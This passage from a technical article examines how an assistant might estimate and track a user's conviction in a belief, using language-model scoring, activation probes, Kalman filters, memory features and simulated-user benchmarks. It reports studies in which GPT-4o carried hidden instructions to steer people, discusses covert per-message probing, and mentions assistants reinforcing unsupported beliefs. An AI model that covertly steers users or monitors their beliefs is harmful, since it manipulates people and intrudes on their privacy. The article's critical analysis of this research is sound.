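| Predictor | Correlation | Root mean squared error | Average absolute error |
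|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 16.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Always "no change" | None | 22 to 23 | 15.7 |

The last row shows the error from always predicting no change, calculated from the size of the changes people reported. Only GPT-4o clearly beat this baseline on average absolute error, and Llama did worse than it despite a correlation of 0.44. Correlation stays the same if every predicted change is doubled, so a model that exaggerates changes can still score well on it. A developer could correct for this by scaling down the predictions, but would need real ratings to know by how much.

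The models also had help that an assistant usually lacks. The prompt gave them each person's starting rating. Because extreme ratings tend to become less extreme, that number helps predict the change even without the conversation. Take the slider from the earlier example, with a typical error of 11.2 points and a standard deviation of 25 among first ratings. If people's real changes were unrelated to where they started, measurement error alone would produce a correlation between the first rating and the change of

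−11.2² / (25 × 22) ≈ −0.23.

A program given only the starting ratings could therefore reach about 0.23 by predicting that high ratings would fall and low ones would rise. Researchers would have to compare the models with such a program to find out how much the text adds.

An assistant with no starting rating could try to infer one from the user's early messages. If it did so with GPT-5's error of 13.5 points, then added a predicted change with an error of 20 points, its estimate of the user's current rating would be off by √(13.5² + 20²), or about 24 points, assuming the errors were independent. That is about as bad as ignoring the messages and guessing the group's average. The assistant might do better to judge the user's current belief directly from their latest messages, though politeness and silence would still make this difficult.

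More personal information made little difference. When the researchers added participants' age, income, personality scores and other details, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.384 to 0.424. These results would give a company little support for collecting such details to track conviction, or for defending the practice under the legal limits on inference.

Accuracy also varied with the assistant's goal. When the assistant had personal details, GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54 if the goal was harmful, but the four models' correlations ranged from only 0.18 to 0.34 if it was beneficial. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious persuasion makes belief change easier to predict. If so, a tracker could be least accurate when the influence is subtle.

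All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may predict better, but noise in people's ratings limits how accurate any model can be. With the slider errors assumed above, even perfect predictions of how much each person's belief had changed would differ from the change they reported by about 16 points.

### Reading the model's activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on a language model's activations. For each token in a conversation, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers. A developer picks one layer and one token, such as the last token of the user's message, and calls that list *h*. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an attempt at persuasion has worked, the probe computes a probability

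*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>).

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum, and *b* is a constant. The developer trains the probe on conversations with known answers. The penalty for a prediction *p* is −log *p* when the answer is yes and −log(1 − *p*) when it is no. If the answer is yes, a prediction of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.30. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimize the average penalty and leaves the language model unchanged.

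Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes of this kind on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They used only about 100 conversations for each answer, all written by GPT-4o. They then applied the probes to conversations in which one person tried to get another to donate to charity, and computed a new probability after every turn.

In one conversation where the attempt failed, the probe's estimate of the probability of persuasion fell sharply, as it should have, when the person said that they chose their own charities. But the estimate rose again at turns 19 and 20, because the two were exchanging friendly goodbyes such as "Have a nice day!" The probe had apparently learned to detect friendliness as well as persuasion. If the migraine user ignored every caveat about placebo effects and then wrote "thanks, you've been so helpful", a similar probe might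 give a high probability that the caveats had convinced her. The score from another of the team's probes, which measured agreeableness, dropped when someone asked a clarifying question.

In the charity conversations, the persuasion probe was most accurate around turns 8 to 12, when people typically said whether they would donate, and less accurate once the closing small talk was included. In a second set of conversations, written by language models, the person usually decided in the last turn or two, and the probe separated successful from failed persuasion perfectly at the second-to-last turn. A probe can therefore look much better on simulated users than on real ones.

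The charity dataset had too few failed attempts, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting which conversations a machine had written. The dataset also counted a donation as success, but people may donate out of politeness without changing their minds. Even a perfect probe for this label would give the probability that someone had agreed to donate, so an output of 0.9 would not mean that the person had a credence of 90% in anything.

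Probes are fast and add almost no computation, because the assistant already computes the activations in order to reply. A probe could check every message without leaving any trace in the conversation.

Researchers have also used probes to study what a model infers about its user. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on a chat version of Llama 2 to estimate the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They showed the results on a dashboard beside the chat, where users could see and change them. Age and education usually stay the same throughout a conversation, which makes them easier to infer than a belief that may change from one message to the next. Jaipersaud and colleagues had mixed success even with stable traits. When they estimated people's personalities from the charity conversations, no method was consistently best, and probes did better than asking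 a language model directly for only some traits.

Results from newer models show why a probe for conviction could go wrong. Nguyen and Salim also measured attention, which determines how much each part of a text influences what the model computes next. They tested ten models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, from 2026. In nine of the ten, attention to a false claim was significantly higher when the model failed to confirm that the user believed it. Reducing that attention in one version of Llama raised its accuracy at confirming beliefs from 73.9% to 82.4% and barely affected its ability to check facts. The same change made almost no difference in a version of Qwen 3.5.

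If a model mixes up what the user believes with what is true, a probe may do so too. In ordinary conversations, people are probably surer of true claims than of false ones, so a probe could score well by detecting truth and then fail on a user who is certain of something false. The training data would have to include many people who firmly believe false claims and many who are unsure of true ones, along with their own ratings of how sure they were when they wrote each message. With those ratings, a developer could train the probe to predict a number from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no, but would have to collect them from a large number of people before the probe could estimate certainty for anyone else.

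## Updating an estimate across turns and sessions

A score based on one of the migraine user's messages can easily be off by 20 points. A tracker that replaced its estimate after every message would mostly record these errors, but it would miss real changes if it ignored new messages. It needs a rule for how far each new score should move the estimate, and another for how quickly an old estimate becomes less reliable.

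### A running estimate of one belief

In 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published a method for following a changing quantity, such as the position of a spacecraft, through noisy measurements. The simplest Kalman filter stores an estimate *m* and a variance *P*, which is the square of the estimate's typical error. When a reading *z* arrives with error variance *R*, the filter computes a gain,

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*),

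and then updates both numbers:

*m*<sub>new</sub> = *m* + *K*(*z* − *m*), *P*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − *K*)*P*.

The gain is how far the estimate moves toward the reading, as a fraction of the distance between them. It is close to 1 when the old estimate is much less certain than the reading, and close to 0 when the old estimate is much more certain.

Suppose the tracker starts with an estimate of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, so the variance *P* is 225. The user writes "the supplement is what stopped them", and a language model scores the message at 80 with a typical error of 20, so the error variance *R* is 400. The gain is 225/(225 + 400) = 0.36, so the estimate moves 36% of the way from 60 to 80, to 67.2. The variance falls to 0.64 × 225 = 144, which gives a standard deviation of 12.

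A week passes before the next session. The user may have had an attack or talked to her neurologist in that time, so the filter adds variance to account for changes in her belief that it could not observe. If her belief typically changes by 9 points in a week, the filter adds 81, the square of 9. The estimate stays at 67.2 because there is no new reading, but the variance returns to 225 and the standard deviation to 15.

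With one reading a week, this cycle would repeat indefinitely. The gain would be 0.36 each time, and the standard deviation would never fall below 12. Asking her to move the slider would help more. With the slider error of 11.2 points assumed earlier, one answer would reduce the standard deviation from 15 to 9, about as much as three text readings at once. If she stayed away for six weeks, the variance would grow to 144 + 6 × 81 = 630, a standard deviation of 25. That equals the assumed spread of ratings among all users, so the stored 67.2 would be no more accurate than guessing the average.

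The figure of 81 is invented, and a developer would need to replace it with an estimate from repeated ratings by real users. Beliefs can also change more within one session than that figure allows for a whole week. In PUPPET, the dataset of chats in which GPT-4o often had hidden instructions to steer people, rating changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Removing about 16 points of slider error leaves √(22² − 16²), or about 15 points of real change per conversation. A filter for chats like those would have to add variance during the session as well as after it.

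### Where the filter's assumptions fail

The filter treats the error in each reading as independent of the others, but a user who hedges out of politeness will probably do so in most of her messages. Suppose the 20-point error combines a lasting error of 16 points in scoring this user with 12 points of noise that varies by message (16² + 12² = 20²). After twenty messages in one session, the filter would report a standard deviation of 4.3 points, but its typical error would be about 15 points, the same as before the first message. A filter that allowed for the lasting error could reduce the typical error to 11 points, but more messages would barely improve on that. An occasional slider rating would help because it doesn't depend on her writing style. If she answered 60 while her messages kept scoring 80, the tracker could attribute part of the difference to her style and correct later scores.

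The filter's bell curve also extends past 100, where the slider ends. With an estimate of 95 and a standard deviation of 12, the curve puts about a third of the probability above 100. For a credence *p*, a developer can run the filter on the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit. On that scale, going from 95% to 99% is about ten times as large a step as going from 50% to 54%. This suits probabilities, because reducing one's doubt from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 takes strong evidence. But an answer of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so the developer would have to replace it with a lower number.

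Sudden changes of mind cause a different problem, because the filter adjusts to them slowly. Suppose the tracker estimates a user's conviction at 85, with a standard deviation of 15, when she learns that her neurologist changed her prescription in the same week that she started the supplement. Her conviction drops to 20. After three messages that each score 20, the filter's estimate is still 44. It could react faster by checking how unlikely each reading is. The typical difference between reading and estimate should be √(225 + 400) = 25 points, so a difference of 65 should occur less than 1% of the time. After a difference that large, the tracker can raise the variance of its estimate so that the next readings count for more. A sarcastic message could produce the same difference, though, so it would be safer to ask her.

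People also differ in how much they change, so a filter with the same setting for everyone would adjust its estimates too much for people who change little and too slowly for people who change a lot.

The assistant also influences the belief it is measuring. Engineers account for known influences by adding a term to the filter, such as the distance a rocket's engine should have pushed it. An assistant could add the expected effect of its last reply, but that effect varies from user to user. Errors can also reinforce themselves. If the tracker wrongly puts the migraine user at 85, the assistant may argue harder against the supplement. She may then defend it more firmly than she otherwise would, and her message would score close to 85.

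### Tutoring software has an answer key

Tutoring programs have long kept running estimates of what students know. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, described a still widely used method for estimating whether a student has learned a particular skill. *pyBKT* (2021) explains that others later named it Bayesian knowledge tracing because its formulas agree with Bayes' theorem. *StanBKT* (2026) classifies it as a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes over time and produces the answers the program observes. The Kalman filter has a similar structure, but its hidden quantity can take any value, while a skill in knowledge tracing is either learned or unlearned.

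The program stores the probability *L* that the student has learned the skill. It also needs three fixed probabilities: *S*, that a student who has learned the skill slips and answers wrongly; *G*, that a student who has not learned it guesses correctly; and *T*, that a student learns it between one question and the next. After a correct answer, Bayes' theorem gives

*L*′ = *L*(1 − *S*) / [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*],

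and after a wrong one,

*L*′ = *LS* / [*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*)].

The program then allows for learning:

*L*<sub>next</sub> = *L*′ + (1 − *L*′)*T*.

For a student with an estimated 50% chance of knowing a skill, a 10% chance of slipping, a 20% chance of guessing and a 10% chance of learning, a correct answer raises the estimate to 84% and a wrong one lowers it to 20%.

The standard model assumes that students never forget, according to a survey also called *Knowledge Tracing* (2022). A version that tracks conviction would need a second probability, that a person stops believing something. It would also need more than two states, since the difference between a conviction of 60 and one of 85 matters.

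Checking such a version would be harder. In the example, the program estimates an 84% chance that the student has learned the skill, so it predicts about a 79% chance that the next answer will be correct (0.84 × 0.9 if the skill is learned, plus 0.16 × 0.2 if it is not). The answer key then shows whether the answer was right. A developer can compare thousands of predictions with the results and choose values for slipping and guessing that fit the students' answers. This comparison reveals when a model predicts badly, although good predictions don't prove that the hidden state is knowledge.

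Politeness and sarcasm act like slips and guesses in a conviction tracker. A tracker could predict how firm the migraine user's next message will sound, then compare that prediction with the message's score. But if the scorer always mistakes her politeness for doubt, the prediction and the score will agree because both contain that mistake. There is no answer key for how sure she is, and her own slider rating, which comes closest, also contains errors.

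### What memory features keep

The memory features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly hold text about the user, not the estimate and variance that a filter would need to resume after a break. Their documentation from 2026 shows large differences in what could happen to the migraine user's belief:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could memory include a belief about her health? | Yes, if she shares it | Not unless she turns on sensitive topics | Yes, if Memory is on |
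| If she deletes the chat | A separate saved memory may remain | The memory entry remains | Gemini stops using information from that chat to personalize replies |
| If she wants to correct it | She can tell ChatGPT or edit the summary | She can tell Claude or edit the topic | She can edit the summary, where available |

The ChatGPT column comes from OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, and the Gemini column from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers published with it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude's memory consists of separate topics, which Claude updates during the chat. An older version, which some business customers still have, summarized conversations once a day and removed the content of deleted chats. By default, Claude's memory excludes sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics,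 and therefore many of the beliefs that a conviction tracker would be most likely to follow. If the user allows sensitive topics, a notice appears whenever Claude saves one, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

Memory systems have trouble with all kinds of old information. The technology site Thurrott quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT's earlier saved memories often became stale, could contradict one another, and relied on users to manage updates. OpenAI tests the newer system with questions whose right answer depends on the date. Software can use the calendar to update an entry about a trip, but a belief has no scheduled end date. "Thinks the supplement stopped her migraines" could stay accurate for years or become wrong within days, and the entry itself wouldn't show whether it was still accurate. A variance that grows with time would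 at least show that the entry was getting less reliable.

Retracting a belief can take several steps. If the migraine user decides that the new prescription helped, not the supplement, selecting "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT makes it less likely to bring up the supplement but doesn't delete the source. According to OpenAI's help article, completely removing a saved memory requires deleting the memory, the chat where the user first shared the information, and any other copies. Correcting a belief in Claude is simpler because a change to one topic applies to every later conversation. But replacing "believes in the supplement" with "credits the prescription" removes the earlier belief from the entry, and a belief trajectory needs both beliefs and their dates.

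A contradiction is harder to handle than a retraction, because the user may not have meant to withdraw anything. In March she writes that the supplement stopped her migraines, and in May that she isn't sure it does anything. She may have changed her mind, or had a bad morning, or started talking about headaches in general. If the software overwrites the March entry, it is acting like a filter with a gain of 1, so a single sarcastic remark could wipe out months of evidence. If it keeps the March entry and ignores the new message, the gain is 0. Storing both sentences with their dates would let a later model weigh them, provided that the model can do so properly. (The BeliefShift benchmark tests how consistently language-model agents handle changing opinions across sessions.)

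### Letting a language model do the updating

A developer could skip the filter and ask a language model to revise its own estimate as the conversation goes on. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested how well seven open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, update over many turns. In the simplest task, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and gave the chance of heads on the next flip. With no prior preference for any bias, the correct answer is

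(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far),

or 73% after 15 heads in 20 flips. The models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%. A tracker with the second fault might put the migraine user near 100 after a few firm sentences.

The medical task is closer to the problem of reading people who hedge or exaggerate. A simulated patient revealed symptoms over several turns, either accurately or in a style that exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a self-diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%, but they did not reliably use this to correct their judgments of the case's urgency. Adding a model's own guess about the style to the question reduced the error for several models. A conviction tracker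 might benefit from the same step. It could first ask whether the user tends to hedge, then include the answer when asking how sure she is.

Taking part in the conversation also affected the models' judgment. Samanta and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a quarrel. Models that talked with a simulated version of the poster were less likely to blame the poster than models that received the same facts as a plain list. The difference was largest early on, and it shrank in the larger models as evidence accumulated. Part of the difference may come from the simulator, which rewrote the facts in the poster's voice. Still, the result is a reason to have a separate model, rather than the assistant talking to the user, estimate her conviction.

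Retractions are the subject of BeliefTrack, a benchmark that Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, built from two logic puzzles. In one, the model sees number sequences labeled yes or no and lists every rule that still fits, much like the 2-4-6 task described earlier. In the other, it uses instrument readings to list the possible faults in a circuit. A program computes the correct list after every turn, which allows the researchers to separate three kinds of failure. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, without special training:

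| Failure | Rules | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong list after evidence that should change nothing | 47.0% | 43.2% |
| Gives a wrong list after a correction to earlier evidence | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Gets the list right, but not when irrelevant remarks are added | 83.7% | 95.4% |

Under the strict scoring, a model fails an item if it makes the error in any of three attempts. Larger models did better but still made many mistakes. In a pilot with irrelevant remarks, GPT-5.2 and two other leading models of the time had error rates from 20.0% to 46.7%. Untrained models failed more often when a correction came long after the original mistake, which could be a problem for users who retract a statement months later. Telling models to track the evidence carefully didn't reliably help, and it raised Qwen3.5-9B's failure rate after corrections in the rule puzzle from 60% to 69%.

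Training helped much more. When Xu and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the correct list, failures after corrections fell to 8.0% on rules and 15.9% on circuits. But this reward requires a program that can compute the right answer, which doesn't exist for how sure a user is. The skill might also transfer badly, because the irrelevant remarks in BeliefTrack include appeals to authority and signs of stress. These don't help diagnose a broken circuit but could be strong evidence of how firmly a user holds a belief. The researchers warn that a model trained to filter out such remarks may become less responsive to people.

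Newer models can largely do the arithmetic of updating an estimate, at least on small problems. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify an invented protein from up to six experiments, given the exact probability of every result. Models that answered immediately did badly, but recent open-weight models that reasoned first came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of simulations it had not run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and its error fell almost to zero.

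Language models give less consistent probabilities across separate conversations than within one. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with critics. When they asked about each event in a new chat, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and rule. When they asked in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. Filbry and colleagues recommend storing an explicit record of a model's beliefs to keep them consistent between conversations. A conviction tracker could do this by saving the filter's estimate and variance. Ordinary code would do the calculation, and a language model would only score the messages.

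All three studies test how a model reasons, but none tests whether it can infer a real person's beliefs. Xu and colleagues note that their benchmark requires the model to work out what it should believe given the evidence, while a tracker has to infer what someone else believes. Filbry and colleagues could give their models the exact probability of every experimental result, but nobody can give an assistant the probability that a particular user would write "maybe" if she were 95% sure.

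## Testing trackers with benchmarks and simulated users

To test a conviction tracker, a developer needs conversations that come with the right answers. Annotators can supply them by labeling finished transcripts. A simulated user, usually a language model playing a person, can start from a belief that the developer chooses. Or real people can rate their own beliefs as they talk. What a good score means depends on the source of the answers:

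| Design | Source of the right answer | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transcript | The script, or people who read it | Whether a tracker reads the text as the annotators did | Whether the tested assistant changed anyone's mind |
| Live simulated user | A number stored in the simulator, or the model's own report | How the simulated user responds to different assistants | Whether people would respond the same way |
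| Real people | Their own ratings | Whether estimates match ratings and, with random assignment, whether an assistant moved people on average | The exact belief behind an imprecise rating |

### Labeled transcripts

Fixed transcripts are easy to reuse and give every tracker the same test. If developers script the conversation, they also know when each belief changes. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) plans belief changes for particular turns, then has a language model write the dialogue around them. A tracker can then be tested on questions such as what a speaker believed before turn 5. But because the model is told to express each change, the clues may be plainer than a real person's.

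*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,400 much longer histories, each with 10 to 50 sessions. They are divided equally among health, politics, personal values and product preferences. Trained annotators wrote 960 of the histories, and a language model generated the other 1,440. A schedule determines what happens in each session. The user's belief may stay the same or change because of new evidence. The user may also contradict an earlier statement, or talk in a setting that could nudge them without offering any evidence.

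Three annotators read each history and scored the user's belief at the end of every session on five to eight aspects of the topic, from −1 (strongly negative) to 1 (strongly positive). They agreed well, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This shows only that they read the text in similar ways, because no real user held these beliefs and nobody can check whether the scores were right. The labels also combine stance and strength in one number, so they are as ambiguous as a rating of how much a user agrees with a claim.

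The tested model reads the latest session, in some runs with the five most relevant earlier ones, and predicts the labels. Let *b* be the annotators' label and *g* the model's guess. In sessions with new evidence, *Belief Revision Accuracy* is the average of

1 − |*g*<sub>after</sub> − *b*<sub>after</sub>| / |*b*<sub>after</sub> − *b*<sub>before</sub>|,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the label falls from 0.6 to 0.2, a guess of 0.3 scores 0.75 and a guess of 0.6 scores 0. A guess of −0.4 scores −0.5, although the paper gives the range of the metric as 0 to 1.

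The *Contradiction Resolution Rate* measures how often the model acknowledges that a user has contradicted an earlier statement and tries to reconcile the two. Human raters judge this and can give partial credit. The *Evidence Sensitivity Index* is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's guess moved by more than 0.15, minus the same share for sessions designed to test drift. The guesses are not compared with the labels, so a model that moved in the wrong direction after every piece of evidence, and stayed still otherwise, would get a perfect score of 1.

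### A score that rewards missing a change

The fourth metric, the *Drift Coherence Score*, has a more serious problem. It applies to sessions without new evidence, in which the label should hardly change. Write Δ*g* for the change in the model's guesses since the last session and Δ*b* for the change in the labels. The score is 1 minus the average of

(Δ*g* · Δ*b*) / (|Δ*g*| |Δ*b*| + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. The dot means multiplying the two changes for each aspect of the topic and adding up the results. Apart from ε, the fraction is 1 if the guesses and labels moved in the same direction and −1 if they moved in opposite directions.

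If the label doesn't change, Δ*b* is zero, so the numerator is zero and the session scores 1 whatever the model predicts. A model whose guess jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 scores the same as one that correctly stays at 0.1, so the metric can't detect false alarms about a stable belief. When the label does change, a model that follows it exactly scores about 0, and one that moves the opposite way scores about 2.

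These are the results for four of the seven models when they could see earlier sessions:

| Model | Belief Revision Accuracy | Drift Coherence Score | Contradiction Resolution Rate | Evidence Sensitivity Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

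All seven models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current assistants. Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between following real changes and resisting drift. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit this pattern, but across all seven models the first two scores correlate positively, at about 0.5. GPT-4o could also score well on the first metric and badly on the second because its guesses tend to move with the labels.

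Myakala and colleagues also interpret low drift scores as evidence that models nudge users toward new beliefs. The benchmark can't show this, because the tested models never talked to the users. A user who writes "the supplement is what stopped them" in session 12 of one of the histories will write it whether the tested model is flattering or blunt. To find out whether an assistant changes its users' beliefs, a researcher has to let different assistants talk to similar users and compare the users' beliefs afterward.

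Some transcripts have labels from the people who held the beliefs. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people explain a view and mark replies that changed it. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) paired 3,016 marked replies with unmarked replies to the same posts. They asked eight language models to play the poster and decide whether each reply had changed their view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. Some of these may not be real errors, since a poster may have left a reply unmarked because they never read it. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so a developer can't check one model's judgments of belief change just by asking another model.

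### A simulated user with a stored belief

A live simulated user can respond to whatever the assistant writes. The simplest version is a language model instructed to play a person and report a belief after each turn. In the PersuasionTrace project, Moore and colleagues built a simulator that instead stores the belief as a number and calculates how it changes.

The simulator uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with probabilities attached. For each claim, a language model proposes related beliefs and how they affect the claim. Another model then estimates how likely an American adult would be to accept each combination of statements. The probabilities don't come from a survey of real people. The 27 networks average 3.45 related beliefs each.

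When a message arrives, the simulator takes three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five arguments. It scores how far each one supports the persuader's goal, which beliefs it concerns, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility.
2. The network adjusts the probabilities of those beliefs, and the change spreads to the claim. Each simulated user responds to a particular style of argument, such as logic or emotion.
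3. A language model reads the updated network and the conversation so far, then writes the user's reply.

In the second step, the simulator updates the odds of the belief. If *s* is the support score, from 0 to 1, the strength of the evidence is *u* = 2(*s* − 0.5). The force of the argument, *f*, depends on its relevance and style. The simulator multiplies the odds by 1 + *fu* for a supportive argument and divides them by 1 + *f*|*u*| for an opposing one.

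Suppose a simulated version of the migraine user gives a 40% probability to "this supplement prevents migraines in clinical trials." She gives a 70% probability to "the supplement stopped my migraines" if the statement about trials is true, and 30% if it is false, so her credence in the claim about her own migraines is 46%. An assistant trying to convince her describes a favorable trial. With a support score of 0.9 and a force of 0.5, the odds of the statement about trials rise by a factor of 1.4, which raises its probability from 40% to 48%. Her credence in the claim about her own migraines rises only from 46% to 49%, because the trial is just one reason for or against it.

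Moore and colleagues compared this simulator with two plain language-model users, one of which also received a description of the linked beliefs in its instructions. The table converts their results to a scale from 0 to 100:

| User | Human-likeness score | Movement from repetition, compared with GPT-5's arguments | Gap between arguing for and against | Replay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | −6.9 points | 7.7 points | 14.3 points |
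| Plain language model | 64.7 | +7.6 points | 15.4 points | 14.5 points |
| Language model with linked beliefs | 64.2 | +9.8 points | 23.6 points | 14.5 points |
| Real people | 80.0 | Not tested | Not tested | 15.1 points |

An LLM judge running on GPT-5.4 assigned the human-likeness score after reading each conversation and the changes in belief. The score of 81 shows that a language model rated the conversations as human-like, which is weaker evidence than a match with what people actually did.

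The plain models showed a clearer fault in the repetition test, in which a deliberately bad persuader wrote only "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim, on every turn. Both plain language models moved further in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. On a claim about internet censorship, repetition moved one of them by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one point from the same starting belief.

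This fault changed which persuaders looked best. Moore and colleagues tested the repetitive persuader and five leading language models against every simulator. The repetitive persuader came second out of six with the plain model, first with the model given the linked beliefs, and last with the Bayesian network. The last-place result is more believable, but the real participants had talked only to GPT-5, so the study can't confirm the ranking. A developer who used plain simulated users to choose an assistant's strategy might end up with one that works only on language models.

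The plain models also responded unevenly to arguments for and against the same claim. In one pair of conversations about letting felons vote, the model with linked beliefs moved 92 points when GPT-5 argued for the claim, but didn't move when GPT-5 argued against it from the mirrored starting point. Testing a tracker with such users could give very different results depending on which side the assistant took.

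The replay test was the closest comparison with real people. Each simulator started with a real participant's beliefs and went through a new conversation, and the researchers compared its resulting beliefs with those of real participants who had started from similar positions. The three simulators' errors differed by only a quarter of a point, and all the data came from one claim. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal. All three simulators had smaller errors than when real participants were compared with each other, but this doesn't make them realistic, because a simulator that always ended near the group's average would usually be closer to any given person than another person would be.

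The Bayesian network is useful for testing trackers because it provides the right answer as a number after every message. But a language model turns that number into words, so a tracker could learn how this particular model writes when the number is 80 and still misread a real person who is 80% sure. Each claim also needs its own network, and the simulator largely leaves out trust and threats to a person's identity, which can matter a lot in long relationships with an assistant.

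### How simulated users differ from real ones

A user who objects when an assistant challenges her gives fairly direct evidence of conviction, so a useful simulator should object when real users would. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated, then had language models write the user's next message. Among the real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time after challenges and after endorsements alike.

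GPT-6 Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a view, GPT-6 Luna pushed back 16% of the time if another language model judged the view correct and 58% of the time if not. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained why it was wrong. A simulated migraine user might likewise respond to an assistant's agreement by pointing out that her own evidence is weak. The tracker would then record doubt that the real user would never have expressed.

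When simulating users, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements, as people do, but they pushed back after 50% and 43% of challenges, respectively, compared with 21% for real users in the same conversations. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate closer to that of real users but didn't make it respond more to being challenged. Huang used language models to label the messages, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the simulators differ enough that a developer should check each one separately.

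Simulated users also change their minds differently from real people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK rated their views on three topics, read Reddit comments and rated their views again on a five-point scale. Six language models then tried to predict each person's second rating from the first rating, the comments and the person's background. On average, GPT-5 Mini was off by only 0.01 points because errors in opposite directions canceled out, but for a typical individual it was off by 0.82 points. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by 0.64.

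The models changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of which comments were convincing were almost unrelated to people's. All six models gave unrealistic first and second ratings when they had to invent a person's first rating from age, personality and other background details. Developers need to give a simulated user at least a real starting belief, because a biography alone doesn't make it realistic.

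A simulated user's errors can also build up over a conversation. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded discussions among 2,788 people in groups of four, who privately rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and afterward. The researchers then had language models play the participants. With Llama-3.1-8B, the spread of private opinions within a group shrank by 0.34 points, compared with 0.10 points among the real people. Models made worse predictions when they continued from their own earlier messages than from real ones. A forty-turn test with a simulated user has the same weakness, because each unrealistic reply becomes part of the history that shapes the next.

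Simulated users probably also make tracking too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used an AI agent for various tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity. Tests without a realistic mix of politeness, sarcasm and unclear wording will therefore tend to overstate a tracker's accuracy.

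The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A tracker could therefore do well in a simulated test and still misjudge people whose English differs from the simulator's.

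### A 12-turn test of unsupported beliefs

Simulated users are useful for testing situations that researchers would not want to create for real people. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, a pilot from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined whether an assistant increasingly confirms a user's unsupported beliefs over 12 turns. (The conference also lists the study as *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*.)

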